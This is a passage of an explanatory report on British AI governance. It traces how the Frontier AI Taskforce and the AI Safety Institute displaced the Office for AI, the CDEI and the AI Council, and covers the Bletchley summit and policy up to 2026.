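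DCMS does not deserve all the blame for this. Its 2022 paper made sector-led regulation the default but left room for new powers where legislation was "the only viable option to address a high-impact risk". Conservative ministers considered such powers in early 2024, and Labour won an election on a promise to introduce them. Both governments knew about the gap and left it open.

Reynolds's objection is harder to dismiss than the older ones. Most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged. If Britain demanded a model for testing before release, a company could launch there late or not at all. How likely that is depends on how much the company values British customers and the testers' findings, and on what the American government would tolerate. Britain has never tried it, so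 there is little evidence either way. The committee proposes legislating at home and seeking an international convention, which would leave companies fewer places to avoid the rules.

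## The Taskforce, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute compared with the older bodies

AISI grew out of a team that ministers created mainly to help Britain build and buy AI. It tests models but has no legal right to see them. Ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023 and gave it an initial £100 million on 24 April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Foundation Model Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and procurement for public services. It would give Britain "sovereign" capabilities, and the first public service pilots would start within six months.

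Safety was part of this plan, largely as a way to encourage people to adopt AI. Michelle Donelan said that safe and reliable systems would give the public and businesses the trust they needed to do so. DCMS had worked from the same theory since 2018.

### From buying models to testing them

On 18 June ministers named Ian Hogarth chair of the Taskforce. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI progress since 2018. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* still referred to seizing opportunities, but it listed safety research ahead of the summit as a key focus for the coming months. AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

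By 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had announced its new name in its first progress report and described its mission as building a research team to evaluate risks at the frontier of AI. Hogarth's examples were AI systems that could write software well enough to help hackers, or model biology well enough to threaten biosecurity. He argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework". He did not mention the public service pilots.

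The official reason for the new name was that frontier risks might be significant, but that doesn't explain why the priorities changed between April and September. ChatGPT, whose release Donelan later called a "Sputnik moment for humanity", had already surprised ministers by April. Three things were new by the end of June: the government had a summit to prepare, companies had offered access that made testing possible, and the Taskforce had a chair with strong views on frontier risks. According to The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, Hogarth had written in the Financial Times earlier that year about the need to "slow down the race to God-like AI", so ministers presumably knew his views when they appointed him.

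When AISI succeeded the Taskforce in November, it took over the safety research and evaluations, while DSIT kept the work on the April aims of using AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities (Markson, 2023, *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*).

### How the Taskforce differed from the Office for AI and the CDEI

| | Office for AI | CDEI | Frontier AI Taskforce |
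|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Secretaries of state at DCMS and BEIS | Secretary of State at DCMS | Prime minister and technology secretary |
| Money | Coordinated a Sector Deal worth up to £950 million | £2.5 million for 12 months in 2019 | £100 million to start with |
| Staff | Civil servants under a deputy director | Equivalent of 29.9 full-time staff in March 2023 | One frontier AI researcher in June 2023; a team with 150 years' combined experience by October |
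| Method | Coordination, training schemes and guidance | Reviews, surveys, guidance and assurance tools | Technical tests of models |
| Access to models | No right of access | No right of access | Early or priority access, promised voluntarily |

*The Office for AI and CDEI columns show the arrangements before DSIT took over.*

The Taskforce had £100 million, 40 times the CDEI's annual budget under Roger Taylor. This looks like the biggest difference, but the £100 million was not an annual budget, and ministers originally intended it for infrastructure and procurement. Hogarth gave no breakdown of it in either progress report.

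The reporting line probably mattered more. The Taskforce sat inside DSIT under the usual Treasury controls, and the department's top official answered for its spending. But Hogarth also reported to the prime minister. When he needed a director to run the civil service side, Downing Street released Ollie Ilott, who had led the prime minister's domestic private office.

Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. When he arrived, DSIT had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join in April and had three years' experience. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the total was 50 years. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put it at 150 years in its second progress report, on 30 October.

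This measure is flattering, since one veteran adds as much to it as several good junior engineers, and it does not reflect the quality of the tests. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported a more modest headcount of 23 technical researchers the following February. That was fewer than the CDEI's whole staff a year before, though AISI also had civil servants. The change was in the kind of people the government employed, who came from places such as DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Hogarth admitted that the government could not match what companies paid them.

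### Evaluation by the state instead of a market

The CDEI had wanted a market of private auditors to do most of the checking. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new body's founding paper, explains why ministers would not wait for such a market to evaluate frontier systems. Few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems. Most evaluations took place inside the companies that built them, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests also needed secret knowledge about weapons or national security, which only governments had.

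The last of these arguments is the strongest. A market might eventually have produced more evaluators, and a law could have given them access to models, but no government would hand classified information about biological weapons to every firm that wanted to audit models.

In practice the two approaches overlapped. By the end of October the Taskforce had 11 partner organisations, including commercial firms such as the AI company Faculty and the cyber security specialist Trail of Bits. ARC Evals, a non-profit that had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, worked on catastrophic risks. So the state also relied on outside testers, but it decided what they should examine, whereas in the CDEI's market the customer would often have been the company whose system needed checking.

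Private auditors would have issued certificates, whereas AISI would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for a company's decision to release it. Its founding paper warned that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's capabilities. This was honest, but it meant that AISI served as an early warning system, and anyone who wanted assurance that a frontier model was safe still had nowhere to get it.

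### What carried over from the older bodies

The AI Council is the clearest link between the older bodies and the new ones. In December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, it sent ministers a memo recommending that Britain build national capability in large language models. A subgroup led by Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, followed this up in the AI Council's *The UK foundation models opportunity* (2023). *The UK foundation models opportunity* proposed seven functions, the first of which was a "proving ground" for rigorously testing what foundation models could and could not do, including before deployment. The other six included growth, adoption, open research and national security.

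The Council finished this briefing in April, after ministers had announced the Taskforce, so the briefing cannot have caused it, though the December memo could have. The Council's package, in which testing was one job among several, also closely resembled the Taskforce as it stood in April 2023, much more than the Taskforce as it stood in September.

Some people and functions carried over as well:

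- **The Taskforce's first head** was DSIT's Head of Digital Regulation, according to the minutes of the AI Council (2023) for 26 April. Digital policy had come to DSIT from DCMS two months earlier, so this official may well have done so too. Ilott was in charge by September.
- **Marc Warner**, a member of the AI Council since 2019, ran Faculty, which became a Taskforce partner.
- **Jade Leung**, who had contributed to the *Future Proof* report of 2021, joined from OpenAI in October 2023. She had never worked for the older bodies, but she had told the government to hire technical experts and was now one of them. By May 2024 she was AISI's chief technology officer, as the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced.
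- **The CDEI's research** was one of several sources that AISI planned to build on when it studied bias, privacy and other effects on society.

None of the Taskforce's leaders came from the older bodies. The seven initial members of its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning; Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment; and Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ. None of the seven was on the AI Council that spring. When an MP asked in October whether the Taskforce included any Council members, Scully (2023), replying for the government in *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, said only that ministers had invited all the Council's members to join a separate group of advisers.

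### How the older bodies ended

The AI Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023, three days after Hogarth's appointment. According to the minutes (AI Council, 2023), officials said they now wanted individual experts to advise on particular issues as needed. They then asked members where Britain should focus its AI safety research. Members replied, among other things, that the aim should be to influence AI technologies before companies released them.

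Ministers confirmed the closure on 7 July. They said in the UK government's *AI Council* (2023) that members' terms were ending and that the new advisers would complement the Taskforce. Terms were supposed to last up to three years, but members such as Warner had served for four, so the end of their terms can hardly be the whole reason for the closure.

The CDEI's advisory board closed on 9 September, two days after the Taskforce presented its own. The government did not announce the closure, and it changed the board's web page without alerting subscribers. Lawrence, who was also the board's interim chair, told The Record that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand. He had led the AI Council's work on testing foundation models, and within three months he had lost both his formal advisory roles.

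In *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), staff at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) thanked the board and described their continuing work on assurance, algorithmic transparency and a competition to tackle bias. UKAuthority reported that in February 2024 Donelan renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and dropped the Office for AI's separate brand because AI had become central to DSIT's work. A new AI Policy Directorate replaced the Office for AI.

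The renamed unit lasted less than a year. In January 2025 the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that DSIT was splitting it up. The Government Digital Service took over its work on public bodies' use of AI, and the AI Opportunities Unit took over its work on assurance. The public attitudes team joined the digital inclusion team. The functions survived, but no single body was responsible for the ethics of data and AI any longer.

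### Whether frontier risk displaced present harms

Critics saw the timing in September 2023 as a choice between two kinds of safety. A former CDEI board member told The Record that the Taskforce was preoccupied with generative AI and long-term security issues it had yet to define, while the CDEI had worked on tools already in use, such as systems that predict welfare fraud. Lawrence thought the focus on AGI was misleading, because even someone who accepted the idea would have to decide what to do about regulation now.

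In Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, a former member made the sharper accusation that concentrating on existential risks "avoids having to consider the detail of what is happening now". Investigating how a government department uses an algorithm means examining that department's policies, which can embarrass ministers in a way that studying hypothetical future models does not.

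DSIT replied that it had appointed the board for a fixed term and was now drawing on a broader range of experts, including former members. This explained the change in committees more than the government's priorities. Ministers addressed those better with the founding of AISI, which they said would examine everything from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI.

The record on that promise is mixed. In October 2023 the Taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in evaluating social harms, but by February she had stepped back from the research director role that Hogarth had announced for her. Hogarth then hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead the work on societal impacts. AISI's testing for misuse concentrated on chemical and biological weapons and cyber attacks.

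Ministers were neglecting the older bodies before they set up the Taskforce, which weakens the claim that it pushed the CDEI aside. A former senior CDEI official told The Record that ministers "weren't invested" in its work, and that the Office for AI had also struggled for influence while its white papers were "delayed and delayed and delayed". Those delays came before the Taskforce existed. The CDEI had published a standard in November 2021 for public bodies to disclose the algorithms they used, and central government had largely failed to adopt it. There is also no sign that the £100 million came out of the CDEI's budget. The Taskforce seems to have attracted attention and talent that the older bodies had never had, and ministers did little to revive the neglected work.

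The dispute was continuing in October 2026, when Breese described legislators as still torn between preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harms such as damage to mental health. Some dangers that sounded speculative in 2023 have since become commonplace. Prime minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that more AI-assisted cyber attacks had been reported that month than in the previous six combined, and that one had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline (Liaison Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). This vindicates the Taskforce's early interest in cyber security, though that work does not help a claimant whom an algorithm wrongly flags for fraud.

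### What the Bletchley summit agreed

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Officials and ministers had spoken to more than 30 countries beforehand, and the government had published a discussion paper that included previously classified information. On the first day the Taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations of four kinds of risk: misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

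The summit had three main results. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, accepting that AI "poses significant risks". Nine leading companies agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Countries commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair and AISI as its secretariat, and South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

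The companies' promise was the most useful of these for Britain, because it gave AISI models to test. It was also the easiest to withdraw, since it was not a law or a treaty. Getting China to sign the declaration was a diplomatic achievement, but the declaration did not require anyone to submit a model for testing.

### AISI from 2023 to 2026

Sunak had announced AISI in a speech a week before the summit. Its mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, and it had three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic safety research and sharing information. Companies would share their information voluntarily. Because AISI was not a regulator, its findings would inform the sector-led approach that DCMS had designed rather than replace it. It would also pass information to DSIT's new Central AI Risk Function, a step towards the monitoring that ministers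 had promised in 2021.

By February 2024 AISI had started testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers, plans for a San Francisco office and a testing platform, Inspect, that anyone could use. The Labour government kept it and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of work on more than 30 frontier systems.

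On 22 July 2026 Burnham abolished DSIT, AISI's parent department, and divided its work between other departments, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out. AISI, AI strategy and public sector adoption of AI went to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce close to the prime minister would drive overall strategy, a different job from that of Hogarth's team. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the enlarged DCMS. The digital service had absorbed the CDEI's work on public bodies, so some of that work is probably back under DCMS.

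That position let AISI address the prime minister directly. On 29 November, its directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, with great uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

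Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day and credited Sunak with founding the institute. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, similar to what the House of Lords had asked for in the DCMS years, and said he would chair it.

His main proposal was a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

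1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Budget also provided £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, though the announcement did not give AISI's share. Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, which would go well beyond what companies promised at Bletchley. For now he is asking the companies to cooperate and offering them AISI's help with evaluation.
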